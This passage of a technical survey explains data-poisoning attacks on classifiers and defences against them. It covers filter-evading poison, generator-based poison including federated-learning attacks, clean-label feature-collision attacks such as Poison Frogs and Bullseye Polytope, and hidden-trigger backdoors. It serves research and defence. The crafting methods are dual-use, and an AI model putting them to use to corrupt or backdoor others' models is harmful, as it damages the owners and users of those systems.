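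In the experiments, $k$ was 5. The defender discards the example if its score exceeds a threshold for that class, chosen so that, say, 95% of the trusted examples score below it. A lower threshold catches more poison but also discards more genuine data. Because the filter runs before training, it works with any learner. A faster version measures distances to only 20 randomly chosen trusted examples.

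The table shows how a linear classifier's test error changed under a bilevel attack that added poison samples equal in number to 20% of the genuine training set. The attacker knew the learner and its data but did not know about the filter.

| Task | Genuine data only | Poison, no filter | Poison, filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam and good mail (Spambase) | 11.2% | 19.5% | 11.4% |
| Digits 7 and 1 (MNIST) | 3.7% | 39.1% | 7.0% |

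On Spambase, the error with the filter was 11.4% at every level of poison from 0 to 20%, so the filter probably removed all the poison. On MNIST, some of the damage remained. Distances are less reliable there because each image has 784 pixels and the defender had only 800 trusted images.

Paudice and colleagues argue that checking a small fraction of the data by hand is practical, but in both experiments they gave the defender a trusted set as large as the training set. A defender with that much clean data could train on it alone.

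Label flipping was harder to filter, because the mislabelled emails were otherwise ordinary. Flipping random labels on Spambase, again at 20%, raised the error to 18.0% without a filter and 14.9% with one, compared with 11.6% for the bilevel attack under the same filter. Paudice and colleagues concluded that an attacker has to trade damage against the risk of detection, and that the so-called optimal attacks had ignored that risk.

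### Attacks that stay within the filter's limits

An attacker who knows about the filter can design poison with it in mind. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested such attacks against five filters. One measures a sample's distance from the average of its class, and another measures that distance only along the line joining the two class averages. The other three measure the distance to the sample's fifth nearest neighbour, its loss under a model trained on all the data, and how far it departs from the main directions in which the data vary. Each filter discarded the most unusual 5% of each class. The attacker could add at most 3% poison, but knew the clean training data, the test data and the defender's procedure.

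The defender in this study had no trusted data and fitted each filter to the poisoned training set, so the poison samples could influence the filters. A nearest-neighbour filter accepts any sample with close neighbours, even if those neighbours are also poison. Six samples in almost the same place each have five near neighbours, however far the group lies from the genuine data. Filters based on class averages are harder to fool because poison making up 3% of the data can barely move an average. To evade these filters, the attacker adds their limits to the permitted set $\Phi$ of the bilevel problem and moves each sample back inside the limits after every step.

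Clustering the poison need not weaken the attack. For support vector machines and logistic regression with two classes, Koh and colleagues proved that if an attacker can produce a given model with many different poison samples, the attacker can also produce it with copies of two samples, one per class, without using more poison in total. The proof assumes a fixed filter whose permitted region for each class is convex. Adding a little random noise to each copy prevents a defender from removing the poison by deleting exact duplicates. Clustering would not help evade the filter of Paudice and colleagues, which compares new samples only with trusted examples, but an attacker could still look for harmful positions within its threshold.

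The attacks raised the test error of a linear support vector machine from 3% to 24% on the Enron spam dataset, and from 12% to 29% on a set of film reviews, whichever of the five filters the defender used. None of the older attacks that Koh and colleagues tried got past the filters. The new attacks did not work on every dataset. One version raised the error from 1% to 8% on features extracted from pictures of dogs and fish, but had almost no effect on the digits 1 and 7. Steinhardt and co-authors had already proved that two of the filters tightly limit the damage on those digits.

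The direct version of the attack, which follows the hypergradient, took 286 minutes to reach 17% error on the Enron data and was too slow to run on the film reviews. A faster version first picks the weights that the attacker wants the owner to learn, as Mei and Zhu had done, then solves for poison that makes those weights optimal. It reached the same error in 27 seconds, without the graphics processor that the slower version used. This method requires a convex problem, so it does not apply to deep networks.

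Two other intuitive defences looked weaker after this study. One is to discard samples on which the trained model has a high loss, but an attacker who knows roughly what the final model will be can choose poison with a low loss under it. The other is to penalise large weights more heavily. Koh and colleagues found that this can make a model more vulnerable, because the model then has less freedom to fit the few poison samples separately from the rest of the data.

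### Producing poison with an autoencoder

For deep networks, attackers still needed a long computation for every poison sample, and staying within a filter's limits made it longer. Training a generator, a neural network that outputs poison samples, spreads this computation over many samples. The attacker optimises the generator's weights instead of the pixels of each sample. After training, the generator can produce any number of samples with one pass through the network each. Because the same weights produce every sample, training also has to find a general pattern of harmful samples rather than a single harmful point.

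Yang, Wu and colleagues (2017) took a first step in this direction with *Generative Poisoning Attack Method Against Neural Networks*. Their generator was an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it. The attacker gives an ordinary image a wrong label and passes it through the autoencoder. The victim model takes a training step on the result, and the attacker measures the model's loss on a group of genuine images. If the loss has risen more than last time, the attacker reinforces the autoencoder's latest change, and otherwise penalises it. The gradient of that loss with respect to the genuine images gives the direction of the change. This procedure is a heuristic substitute for the hypergradient, which requires second derivatives.

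The baseline was a direct method that changes each pixel slightly in turn and measures the effect. The table gives the average time to make one poison sample and the victim model's lowest accuracy under attack, so lower accuracy means a stronger attack. Before the attack, accuracy was 96.8% on MNIST and 71.2% on CIFAR-10.

| Dataset and number of genuine images in the group | Time, direct | Time, autoencoder | Accuracy, direct | Accuracy, autoencoder |
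|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1,000 | 346 s | 3.9 s | 8.8% | 16.6% |
| MNIST, 10 | 4.2 s | 3.8 s | 9.7% | 16.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 1,000 | 3,448 s | 14.4 s | 20.5% | 20.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 10 | 260 s | 12.6 s | 20.8% | 23.4% |

The largest speed-up was 239 times, on CIFAR-10 with a group of 1,000. There was almost no speed-up on MNIST with a group of 10. The autoencoder's attack was clearly weaker on MNIST, but almost as strong on CIFAR-10 with the larger group.

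The direct method is a slow baseline because its computation grows with the number of pixels, a problem that back-gradient optimisation, published later the same year, avoids. The reported accuracies are lower than ordinary training would give, because the victim updated its weights on the poison sample alone, with no genuine data to dilute the effect. Even the unmodified image with a wrong label cut accuracy on MNIST to about 70%. Yang and colleagues acknowledged that regular retraining on a larger scale might weaken the attack.

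Their generator was not trained to make poison look genuine, and they showed how to detect it. On MNIST, every poison sample they tried produced a higher loss than any normal sample. A defender can therefore count the training examples whose loss exceeds a threshold and check the model's accuracy when the count is suspiciously high. Koh and colleagues later showed why this defence works only against attackers who do not expect it.

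### Small changes to every training image

Another way to keep poison close to genuine data is to start with genuine images and cap the change to each pixel. Feng, Cai and Zhou (2019), in *Learning to Confuse*, trained a generator $g$ with weights $\xi$ to do this for a whole training set, leaving the labels alone:

$$\max_{\xi} \sum_{(x,y)} \ell\big(f(x;\theta^*(\xi)),\,y\big) \quad\text{where}\quad \theta^*(\xi)=\arg\min_\theta \sum_{(x,y)} \ell\big(f(x+g_\xi(x);\theta),\,y\big)$$

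The owner trains on images with added noise $g_\xi(x)$, and the attacker wants the resulting model to fail on images without it. The generator's last layer limits its output so that no pixel changes by more than $\epsilon$.

This is again a bilevel problem, and alternating between updates to the two networks did not converge, so Feng and colleagues separated the updates. They train a classifier from random weights on the noisy images and record its weights at every step. Then, for each recorded step, they work out how one more update on the noisy batch would change the weights, and adjust the generator so that this update raises the loss on the clean versions of the images. They repeat the cycle 500 times. Each adjustment accounts for the effect of only one training step, whereas back-gradient optimisation follows the effect of the poison through the entire run. A variant avoids storing the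 record by updating a copy of the generator during training.

With changes of at most about 8 steps out of 255, test accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 77.3% to 28.8%. On a two-class subset of ImageNet, it fell from 88.5% to 54.2%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. On MNIST it fell from 99.3% to 0.25%, far below the 10% expected from guessing, but with a larger limit on the changes of $\epsilon = 0.3$, nearly a third of the range from black to white. The drop on MNIST came suddenly once $\epsilon$ exceeded 0.15. Noise computed against one network also sharply reduced the accuracy of networks with other architectures and, on MNIST, of a random forest and a support vector machine.

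The noise seems to work because classifiers learn it more easily than the content of the images. When Feng and colleagues gave the trained classifiers only the noise, the classifiers predicted the correct label between 73% and 95% of the time. They had learned to rely on the noise, which the clean test images lack.

Feng and colleagues distinguish their method from data poisoning because they change every training example, whereas a poisoner usually controls only a few. Their example is an organisation that has agreed to release its data but does not want others to build a good model from it. In the terms used here, their method is an indiscriminate clean-label attack with 100% poison. An outlier filter fitted to such a dataset would have no genuine images to compare the poison with. An outsider who contributes 1% of a dataset could not rely on this effect, since the model would still learn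 from the clean 99%.

### pGAN: a generator with two opponents

A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two networks against each other. The generator turns random numbers into artificial samples, and the discriminator estimates the probability that a sample is genuine. As the discriminator gets better at telling genuine samples from artificial ones, the generator has to produce more convincing samples. In *Poisoning Attacks with Generative Adversarial Nets*, Muñoz-González, Pfitzner and colleagues (2019) added a third network, a classifier that stands in for the victim's model. They called the combination pGAN.

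The attacker picks a class, such as the digit 5, whose label all the poison will carry. Write $G$, $D$ and $C$ for the generator, discriminator and classifier, $z$ for the random numbers, and $\lambda$ for the share of poison in the classifier's training data. The discriminator sees genuine 5s and generated ones, and training it maximises

$$V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x\,\sim\,\text{genuine 5s}}\big[\log D(x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log\big(1-D(G(z))\big)\big]$$

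$V$ is high when $D$ assigns probabilities near 1 to genuine samples and near 0 to generated ones. If the two are indistinguishable, the best discriminator answers 0.5 every time and $V$ is $2\log 0.5$, or −1.39. The classifier trains on a mixture of genuine samples from all classes and poison, which maximises

$$W(C,G) = -\Big(\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\ell_C(G(z))\big] + (1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_{x\,\sim\,\text{all genuine}}\big[\ell_C(x)\big]\Big)$$

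This is just the ordinary training loss with a minus sign. The whole system solves

$$\min_{G}\;\max_{D,\,C}\;\; \alpha\,V(D,G) + (1-\alpha)\,W(C,G)$$

The generator appears in only two of the terms. It lowers the first by producing samples that the discriminator scores as genuine 5s, and the second by producing samples on which the classifier has a high loss. The weight $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two terms.

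The generator is trained to raise the classifier's loss on the poison, whereas the bilevel problem uses the loss on held-out genuine data. The attacker can then treat the classifier as fixed while updating the generator, so no hypergradient is needed. One attack by Koh and colleagues similarly replaces the held-out loss with the loss on the whole training set, including the poison. The drawback is that a sample with high loss is not necessarily the one that harms the classifier most.

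Training alternates between the three networks. In the MNIST experiments, each cycle consisted of four updates of the discriminator on genuine and generated 5s, four updates of the classifier on its mixture, and one update of the generator. In an ordinary GAN, training can stop when the discriminator does no better than chance. This never happens in pGAN because harmful samples have to differ somewhat from genuine ones, so the attacker has to look for a point where all three objectives have settled. Like other GANs, pGAN can be hard to train, and the generator may produce only a few kinds of sample.

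### How the two weights shape the poison

Muñoz-González and colleagues illustrated the effect of $\alpha$ with two overlapping clouds of points, green and blue, and poison labelled green. At $\alpha = 1$ the classifier has no influence and pGAN becomes an ordinary GAN. The poison then matched the green cloud, which made it nearly harmless because it amounted to extra genuine data. As $\alpha$ decreased, the poison shifted to the region where the clouds overlap. At $\alpha = 0.2$ most of it was still close enough to green points to avoid detection as outliers. At $\alpha = 0$ the discriminator has no influence, and the poison ended up far from the green cloud, as in the early bilevel attacks. It was also outside the overlap, so the intermediate settings do more than blend the two classes.

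In this example, which added 8 poison samples to 40 genuine ones, only the poison made at $\alpha = 0$ did much damage to a logistic regression. Poison made at the more discreet settings barely moved the model's decision boundary. Muñoz-González and colleagues attributed this to the simplicity of the task, which had two features and easily separated classes.

The share of poison during training, $\lambda$, also matters. Setting it to 0.02 because the attacker plans to control 2% of the victim's data gives a weak generator. In the objective above, the discriminator's term affects the generator with weight $\alpha$ and the classifier's with weight $(1-\alpha)\lambda$. At $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 0.45$, these weights are 0.2 and 0.36. At $\lambda = 0.05$ they are 0.2 and 0.04, so the generator learns mainly to evade detection. In experiments on MNIST, generators trained with a small $\lambda$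 did less damage when the amount of poison in the final attack was held at 20%.

### What pGAN achieved

The main tests used two pairs of similar classes: the digits 3 and 5 from MNIST, and sneakers and ankle boots from Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images of the same size. The defender used the faster version of Paudice and colleagues' filter, with 20 random trusted examples, and set it to keep 95% of genuine data. All the poison was labelled "5" or "ankle boot" and replaced genuine images of that class. For each setting, Muñoz-González and colleagues trained five generators and ran each attack ten times.

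With $\alpha = 0.1$, the error on the digits rose from 2.5% without poison to more than 12% when poison made up 40% of the training data. Larger values of $\alpha$ raised the error less. The clothing classifier started with a higher error, 4.75%, but was harder to poison, so vulnerability depends on more than the distance between the two classes.

The 40% figure means that the generator produced four out of every five training images labelled "5", since the two classes were of equal size and the poison replaced only 5s. An attacker with that much control could do far more damage by other means if nobody filtered the data, so the result is better evidence about filtering than about the strength of the attack.

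For every tested $\alpha$ of 0.1 or more, the filter discarded a smaller share of the poison than of the genuine 5s. Genuine handwriting includes some odd-looking digits that lie far from their neighbours, while the generator mostly produces typical shapes. Tightening the filter would therefore remove genuine data faster than poison. At $\alpha = 0$ the filter rejected more of the poison, but still not much, perhaps because a 3 labelled "5" is not far from real 5s.

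Because the poison is unusually regular, a filter that looks for samples too close to their neighbours, rather than too far away, might detect it better. Gulciftci and Gursoy later built filters of this kind against Beta Poisoning, but Muñoz-González and colleagues did not test one.

They also compared pGAN with a form of label flipping in which the attacker makes the change less conspicuous by flipping the labels of the 3s that look most like 5s, or the reverse. pGAN raised the error more and produced only one kind of mistake, while label flipping increased errors in both directions. They did not test bilevel attacks, which would have taken too long on networks of this size.

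In a ten-class test, the attacker wanted the model to classify 3s as 5s. When poison made up 4% of the 10,000 training images, the share of 3s classified as 5s rose from 1.1% to 13.1%, while the overall error increased only slightly. An attacker with a narrow goal thus needs much less poison than one who wants to reduce accuracy in general. The poison still amounted to 400 images, in a dataset with about 1,000 genuine images of each digit.

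The attack also weakened as the dataset grew. With the share of poison fixed at 20%, the gap in error between the poisoned and the clean classifier shrank as the number of training examples rose from 1,000 to 10,000. Muñoz-González and colleagues expected this, because a model trained on more data is more stable. They warned that this result gives little reassurance about targeted attacks or backdoors.

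Several conditions limit how far these results apply to real systems. The attacker sets the labels, and some images labelled "5" look like 3s to a person, so this is not a clean-label attack, and a human annotator would undo part of it. In the two-class tests, the attacker was assumed to know everything about the victim, and the stand-in classifier had the same layers as the victim's. The images were grey and 28 pixels wide, and the networks were simple and fully connected. pGAN did not address the harder problem of generating convincing poison for large colour photographs.

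### Generators in federated learning

An attacker's control over labels is less of an obstacle in federated learning, because the server never sees the participants' data. In each round, the server sends the current model to $B$ participants, who train it on their own data and return the new weights $\omega_i$. The server averages them:

$$\omega = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} \omega_i$$

A malicious participant can influence the result without tampering with the weights, by following the normal training procedure on poisoned data. If the server selects ten participants for a round, one attacker contributes a tenth of that round's average.

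The server has no training examples to inspect, so it can't use the filters described above and can only examine the weights that participants return. Multi-Krum, for example, applies the idea of a nearest-neighbour filter to models instead of images, keeping the sets of weights that lie closest to their neighbours. Other defences compare the directions of participants' updates or monitor the distribution of each participant's weights over time. To get past these defences, poisoned data has to produce a model that looks normal, whether or not the data itself looks normal.

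Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PCDM*, describe how generative attacks on federated learning have tried to evade detection. PoisonGAN generates additional samples to strengthen attacks such as label flipping, but models trained on them differ noticeably from those of honest participants. VagueGAN produces deliberately vague images that cause smaller deviations. However, a GAN's images tend to resemble one another, so models trained on them are unusually consistent, and a server can detect this by monitoring participants' weights over time.

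PCDM replaces the GAN with a diffusion model, which learns to turn noise into images in small steps. During training, the attacker adds a little noise to an image $x_0$ again and again:

$$x_t = \sqrt{1-\beta_t}\;x_{t-1} + \sqrt{\beta_t}\;\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is fresh random noise and $\beta_t$ controls its amount. After enough steps only noise remains. A neural network learns to reverse the steps, so that the attacker can later start from pure noise and obtain a new image. The random start and the many random steps make the results more varied than a GAN's. PCDM adds an adjustable "poisoning vector" that steers how harmful the images are, much as $\alpha$ does in pGAN, and skips some of the steps to suit phones and other small devices.

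The attack is indiscriminate and assumes an attacker who controls one or more participants, can change only their data and gets no outside help. Sun and colleagues tested it on five image datasets against eleven defences, and report that it reduced accuracy more than rival attacks while causing fewer anomalies in the weights. By their own assessment, its stealth is high, VagueGAN's is medium and PoisonGAN's is low, but these ratings reflect defences designed for earlier attacks. VagueGAN also appeared to evade detection until defenders found a new signal in the uniformity of its images, and diffusion models may leave one too.

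## 2018–2020: correctly labelled samples that collide with a target in feature space

Some of pGAN's poisoned samples were visibly mislabelled. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) presented an attack in which every label is correct. The last layer of a network receives an image's features rather than its pixels. A photograph of a dog can be altered so that its features almost match those of one particular photograph of a fish, while a person still sees a dog. Researchers call this a feature collision.

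### Making one poison sample

The attacker in this scenario hasn't seen the victim's training data but knows the feature extractor $\phi$, for example because the victim reuses a public network. The attacker chooses a target image $t$, such as a fish, and a base image $b$ from the class in which the target should end up, such as a dog. The poison sample is the image $x$ that minimises

$$\lVert \phi(x)-\phi(t)\rVert^2 + \beta\,\lVert x-b\rVert^2$$

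The first term is the squared distance between the poison and the target in feature space. When it is close to zero, the last layer gives the two images nearly the same output. The second term is the squared distance between the poison and the base image in pixels. It keeps the poison looking like a dog, so an honest annotator labels it "dog". The number $\beta$ sets the balance between the terms, and a larger value keeps the poison closer to the base image but further from the target in feature space. Both terms can be small at once because tiny changes to many pixels can add up to a large change in the features, a weakness that evasion attacks also exploit.

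The formula doesn't contain the victim's training at all, so the attacker needs no hypergradient and no retraining. Starting from $x_0 = b$, the attacker alternates two steps:

$$\hat{x}_i = x_{i-1} - \lambda\,\nabla_x \lVert \phi(x_{i-1})-\phi(t)\rVert^2, \qquad x_i = \frac{\hat{x}_i + \lambda\beta\, b}{1+\lambda\beta}$$

The first step, of size $\lambda$, changes the pixels in the direction that most quickly brings the image's features towards the target's. The second pulls the pixels back towards the base image by taking a weighted average. If $\lambda\beta$ is 0.25, for example, the result is 80% new image and 20% base image. In the main experiment, Shafahi and colleagues stopped after 1,000 rounds, or earlier if the poison and target were less than 3 units apart in feature space, which was the smallest distance there between any two training images.

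### How the poison moves the boundary

A clean model would classify the finished poison as a fish because it has the features of a fish, but the victim trains on it with the label "dog". If the feature extractor is frozen, training can fit that label only by shifting the decision boundary until the poison lies on the dog side. The target is not in the training set, so no example labelled "fish" lies at the same point in feature space to prevent this shift, and the target ends up on the dog side too.

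Simple geometry gives a condition under which this must happen. Suppose the last layer computes a score $w\cdot\phi(x)+c$ that is positive for dogs. The scores of two images can differ by at most $\lVert w\rVert$ times the distance between their features, so

$$w\cdot\phi(t)+c \;\ge\; \big(w\cdot\phi(p)+c\big) - \lVert w\rVert\,\lVert\phi(p)-\phi(t)\rVert$$

where $p$ is the poison. The target therefore counts as a dog whenever the poison lies further from the boundary than from the target. If the poison ends up 4 units inside dog territory and 3 units from the target, the target is at least 1 unit inside. The attack needs a victim that fits the poison with some room to spare, and a collision that holds in the victim's own feature space.

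### Dogs, fish and a perfect score

Shafahi and colleagues tested the attack on InceptionV3, a public image network. They kept its feature extractor fixed and trained a new last layer on 900 photographs of dogs and 900 of fish. For each of 1,099 test images, they made one poison sample targeting that image and retrained the last layer from random weights. All 1,099 attacks succeeded, compared with 57% for Koh and Liang's earlier influence-function attack on the same task.

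The poisoned models gave the wrong class a median probability of 99.6%. Accuracy on other test images fell from 99.5% by an average of 0.2 percentage points, and by 0.4 at worst, which an owner would be unlikely to notice. The decision boundary turned by an average of 23 degrees, a large change for one image in 1,801, and most of the turn happened during the first pass through the data. This had little effect on other images because a boundary in 2,048 dimensions can turn in many directions in which the genuine images hardly vary.

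The same 2,048 dimensions explain the perfect score, which Shafahi and colleagues say is not generally possible in transfer learning. The last layer had 2,048 weights and only 1,801 examples to fit. With no duplicate images, some choice of weights therefore fits every example exactly, so training was bound to fit the poison too. The attacker would not have had this guarantee against a victim with tens of thousands of photographs. Adding a third class, cats, didn't help the defender, because each class has its own 2,048 weights, and the attack still succeeded on all 100 targets tried.

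The attack's success also didn't depend on how the attacker measured similarity to the base image. When Shafahi and colleagues replaced the second term with a strict limit of 2 steps out of 255 per pixel, the same limit Koh and Liang had used, the success rate was still 100%.

### When the victim retrains every layer

One poison sample was not enough when the victim retrained the feature extractor as well. Shafahi and colleagues demonstrated why with a small version of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, already trained to sort CIFAR-10 images into ten classes. They made a poison frog image that collided with an airplane image, then retrained all the layers for ten passes over the data. The two images overlapped in feature space before retraining. Retraining moved the frog back among the other frogs, while the airplane stayed among the airplanes and the decision boundary barely moved.

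The collision relied on a flaw in the early layers, which responded to a faint pattern of pixel changes as if it were part of an airplane. Training on a single poison sample labelled "frog" corrects that flaw. Owners sometimes do this on purpose through adversarial training, a defence against evasion in which they train a network on perturbed images with the right labels so that it stops responding to the perturbation.

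The repair had two parts. Shafahi and colleagues first blended a faint copy of the target into each base image:

$$b \;\leftarrow\; \gamma\, t + (1-\gamma)\, b$$

with an opacity $\gamma$ of up to 0.3. The poison then contains some of the target's real content, which the network can't dismiss as easily as a faint perturbation. They also made about 50 poison samples from 50 different base images. To resist, the network would have to find features that separate the target from all of them at once while keeping it among its own class. In the successful attacks the network did not manage this, and retraining carried the target into the base class along with the poison.

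The boundary still turned by less than a degree in these attacks. Full retraining moves the target across the boundary, whereas with a frozen extractor the boundary itself moves past the target. Shafahi and colleagues tested which parts of the attack were necessary for one target airplane. The attack failed if they made all 50 samples from the same frog, left out the blending, or blended the images but skipped the collision step.

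With 50 poison samples, the attack made the network classify a bird as a dog in about 60% of trials. There were only 30 trials for each setting, so the true rate could be between about 40% and nearly 80%. Atypical targets seemed easier to attack: the success rate was 70% for the 50 airplanes that the clean network recognised with the least confidence, compared with 53% for airplanes chosen at random. A real difference is plausible, because an image far from the rest of its class has fewer neighbours that help keep its classification correct, but samples of this size could also produce the difference by chance.

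Fifty images are about 0.1% of CIFAR-10's training set. An earlier targeted attack by Suciu and co-authors needed poison to make up at least 12.5% of every training batch. But these experiments started with a fully trained network and introduced the poison only during a short retraining at a low learning rate, so they don't show that the attack would work on a network trained from scratch.

### Why collisions do not carry over to other extractors

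Both versions of the attack assume that the attacker has the victim's feature extractor. Two networks trained on the same images map them to different points in feature space, even if only their random starting weights differ, so a poison that coincides with the target in one network's feature space may be some distance from it in another's.

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, first tried to improve transfer by making each poison collide with the target in many surrogate models at once. Each poison image then had to match all of the target's features, hundreds or thousands of them, in every surrogate. The optimiser often achieved this by making the target visible in the poison image. In one example, the outline of a fish appeared in photographs of hooks, where an annotator would notice it. The poisons also still transferred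 poorly to networks outside the set of surrogates.

According to Goldblum and colleagues, a variant called BlackCard adds two terms to the attacker's objective. One encourages the surrogate to give the poison the base image's label, and the other pushes the poison away from the base image in feature space. They report that BlackCard transfers better than the original collision attack.

### Surrounding the target

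Convex Polytope, an attack by Zhu and colleagues, surrounds the target with several poison samples in feature space, so no single poison has to coincide with it. Suppose the network's last layer, which is linear, assigns the base class to every poison. Then the base class's score minus any rival class's score is positive at each poison. This difference is a linear function of the features plus a constant, so its value at a weighted average of the poisons is the same weighted average of its values at the poisons, which is also positive. The last layer must therefore assign the base class to every weighted average of the poisons, including the target if it is one. Zhu and colleagues also proved the converse: if the target is not a weighted average of the poisons, some linear classifier separates it from them.

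The set of all weighted averages of the poisons is their convex hull. With two poisons it is the line segment between them, and with three it is a triangle. In two dimensions, two poisons can both lie just to the right of the target, closer to it than any other training example, and a straight boundary can still separate them from it. But if the target lies on the line segment between the two poisons, no straight boundary can put both poisons on one side and the target on the other, however far away the poisons are.

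With $m$ surrogate extractors $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_m$ and base images $b_1,\dots,b_k$, the attacker solves

$$\min_{\{x_j\},\,\{c_{ij}\}}\;\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{\big\lVert \phi_i(t)-\sum_{j=1}^{k} c_{ij}\,\phi_i(x_j)\big\rVert^2}{\lVert\phi_i(t)\rVert^2}$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad c_{ij}\ge 0,\quad \sum_{j} c_{ij}=1,\quad \lVert x_j-b_j\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon$$

The numerator is the squared distance from the target to a weighted average of the poisons, and the denominator puts networks with large and small feature values on the same scale. The weights $c_{ij}$ can differ between surrogates, so the target's position relative to the poisons can differ too. The last condition is the perturbation budget. The attacker finds the best weights for the current poisons, takes one gradient step on the pixels, trims any change that exceeds the budget, and repeats.

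Zhu and colleagues also left dropout on while making the poison. Dropout turns off random neurons at each step, so each surrogate behaves like many slightly different networks without using more memory.

The guarantee is weaker in practice than in theory. The hull of five points has at most four dimensions, so it has no volume in a feature space of several hundred dimensions, and the target will almost never lie exactly inside it in a network the attacker has never seen. The attack relies on the target being near the hull and on the victim's decision boundary not passing between the two.

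In the main test, the victim took a network trained on most of CIFAR-10 and trained a new last layer on 500 further images, 50 from each class. Five of the 50 ship images were poison, 1% of the data, and the attacker wanted one particular frog image classified as a ship. Zhu and colleagues used 18 surrogates with six architectures, then attacked eight victims, two of which had architectures not found among the surrogates. Across 50 target frog images, the multi-surrogate collision attack did not exceed 50% success on any victim, while Convex Polytope was close to or above 50% on most of them.

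When the victim retrained every layer, poisons that surrounded the target only in the last layer's feature space almost never worked. Zhu and colleagues then required the poisons to surround the target in the features of several earlier layers too. The attack's success rate rose above 60% on victims whose architectures the attacker had used as surrogates, but remained very low on GoogLeNet, whose design differs most from the surrogates' designs.

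### Putting the target at the centre

*Bullseye Polytope* (Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues, 2020) identified a flaw in this objective. Its value reaches zero as soon as the target enters the hull, so the optimisation does not move the target further in. The target tends to end up just inside the edge, where a small difference between networks can put it outside again.

For example, suppose that three poisons lie at (0, 0), (6, 0) and (0, 6) in a surrogate's feature space, and the target is at (0.1, 3). The target is inside the triangle they form, so Convex Polytope's loss is zero. If the target lies 0.2 further left in the victim's feature space, it is outside the triangle, and a vertical boundary can separate it from all three poisons. A target at the triangle's centre, (2, 2), would have to move by at least 1.4 to leave the triangle.

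Bullseye Polytope aims for the centre by giving every poison the same weight, $1/k$:

$$\min_{\{x_j\}}\;\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{\big\lVert \phi_i(t)-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\phi_i(x_j)\big\rVert^2}{\lVert\phi_i(t)\rVert^2} \quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert x_j-b_j\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon$$

In the triangle, the numerator is now $1.9^2 + 1^2 = 4.61$ at the old position and falls to zero only at the centre. The attacker also no longer has to search for the weights, a step that took about 15 of the 17 hours Convex Polytope needed to compute a set of five poisons.

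The new objective resembles a collision more than it first appears to. Write $\bar\phi$ for the average of the poisons' features. For any one network,

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\lVert\phi(x_j)-\phi(t)\rVert^2 \;=\; k\,\lVert\bar\phi-\phi(t)\rVert^2 + \sum_{j=1}^{k}\lVert\phi(x_j)-\bar\phi\rVert^2$$

When the collision attack uses several poisons, it minimises the left side. Bullseye Polytope minimises only the first term on the right and drops the second, the term that forces the poisons together. In the triangle with the target at the centre, the first term is zero and the second is 48. Zhu and colleagues had described the collision attack as the special case of their own attack with equal weights. Aghakhani and colleagues pointed out that this is wrong, because the collision objective treats each poison separately, and equal weights give Bullseye Polytope instead.

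They repeated Zhu and colleagues' test with the same frog and ship images and the same eight kinds of victim model. The table gives average attack success rates when the victim trained only its last layer and the attacker stopped after 800 optimisation rounds.

| Poison samples among 500 images | Convex Polytope | Bullseye Polytope |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 37.25% | 42.5% |
| 10 | 51.25% | 57.75% |

The new attack succeeds only somewhat more often than Convex Polytope but is much faster, producing ten poison samples in 7 minutes instead of 603. When the victim retrained every layer, a version of the new attack that averages three dropout draws beat Convex Polytope by 26.75 percentage points after 1,500 rounds. Neither attack worked against GoogLeNet.

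Aghakhani and colleagues also tried nine sets of unequal fixed weights, to check whether fixing the weights in advance helped regardless of where it put the target. Success generally rose as the weights became more even, particularly against unfamiliar architectures, which supports their explanation. The weights Convex Polytope found were so uneven that its five poisons were roughly equivalent to three.

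Even a well-centred target often kept its correct class, usually because a genuine frog in the victim's data had features close to the target's. That frog kept the target, and sometimes a few of the poison ships, on the frog side of the decision boundary. Adding more poison helped because it could outnumber such neighbours. Raising the perturbation budget above about 13 steps out of 255 did not help. The main tests allowed 25.5 steps, enough to leave visible noise. With a budget of about 8 steps, five poison samples succeeded 33% of the time.

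The attacker's knowledge of the data mattered more than the choice between the two attacks. In the tests above, the surrogates were trained on exactly the same images as the victim's extractor. When Aghakhani and colleagues trained the surrogates on entirely different CIFAR-10 images, both attacks succeeded only 20–25% of the time and Bullseye Polytope lost nearly all its advantage. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (*Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, 2021) later found that collision attacks in general did worse under common test conditions than in the original experiments.

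All these attacks target a single photograph, but an attacker would more often want a system to misclassify an object from any angle. Aghakhani and colleagues adapted their attack by replacing $\phi(t)$ with the average features of several pictures of the object. They tested this on photographs of cars on a turntable, which they wanted the victim to classify as frogs. With five views of a car, five poison samples fooled the victim on 49.56% of the views the attacker had not used, over 16 percentage points more than with one view.

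### Backdoors that never show their trigger

*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash, 2019) extended feature collisions from single images to a whole class. Someone inspecting data poisoned by BadNets may spot the patch or the wrong labels. The hidden-trigger attack keeps the patch out of the training data.

The attacker chooses a source class, say coffeepots, and a base class, say dogs, and wants any coffeepot with the patch classified as a dog. Pasting the patch onto a coffeepot gives an image $\tilde s$, which the victim never receives. The attacker then changes a picture of a dog, $b$, until its features match those of the patched coffeepot:

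$$\min_x\;\lVert\phi(x)-\phi(\tilde s)\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert x-b\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon$$

The poisoned image looks like a dog, is labelled "dog" and shows no patch. Training on it makes the last layer of the victim's model associate the features of patched coffeepots with dogs. The attacker later puts the patch on a coffeepot so that the model will classify it as a dog.

Saha and colleagues optimise a batch of poisons together so that the backdoor works on new images, because a single collision would work for only one coffeepot image with the patch in one position. In each round, they take a new random set of source images and paste the patch at random positions. They pair each poison with a nearby patched image in feature space, using every patched image once, and move the poison a small step towards its partner. Over thousands of rounds, the poisons spread out across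 the region of feature space that patched images occupy.

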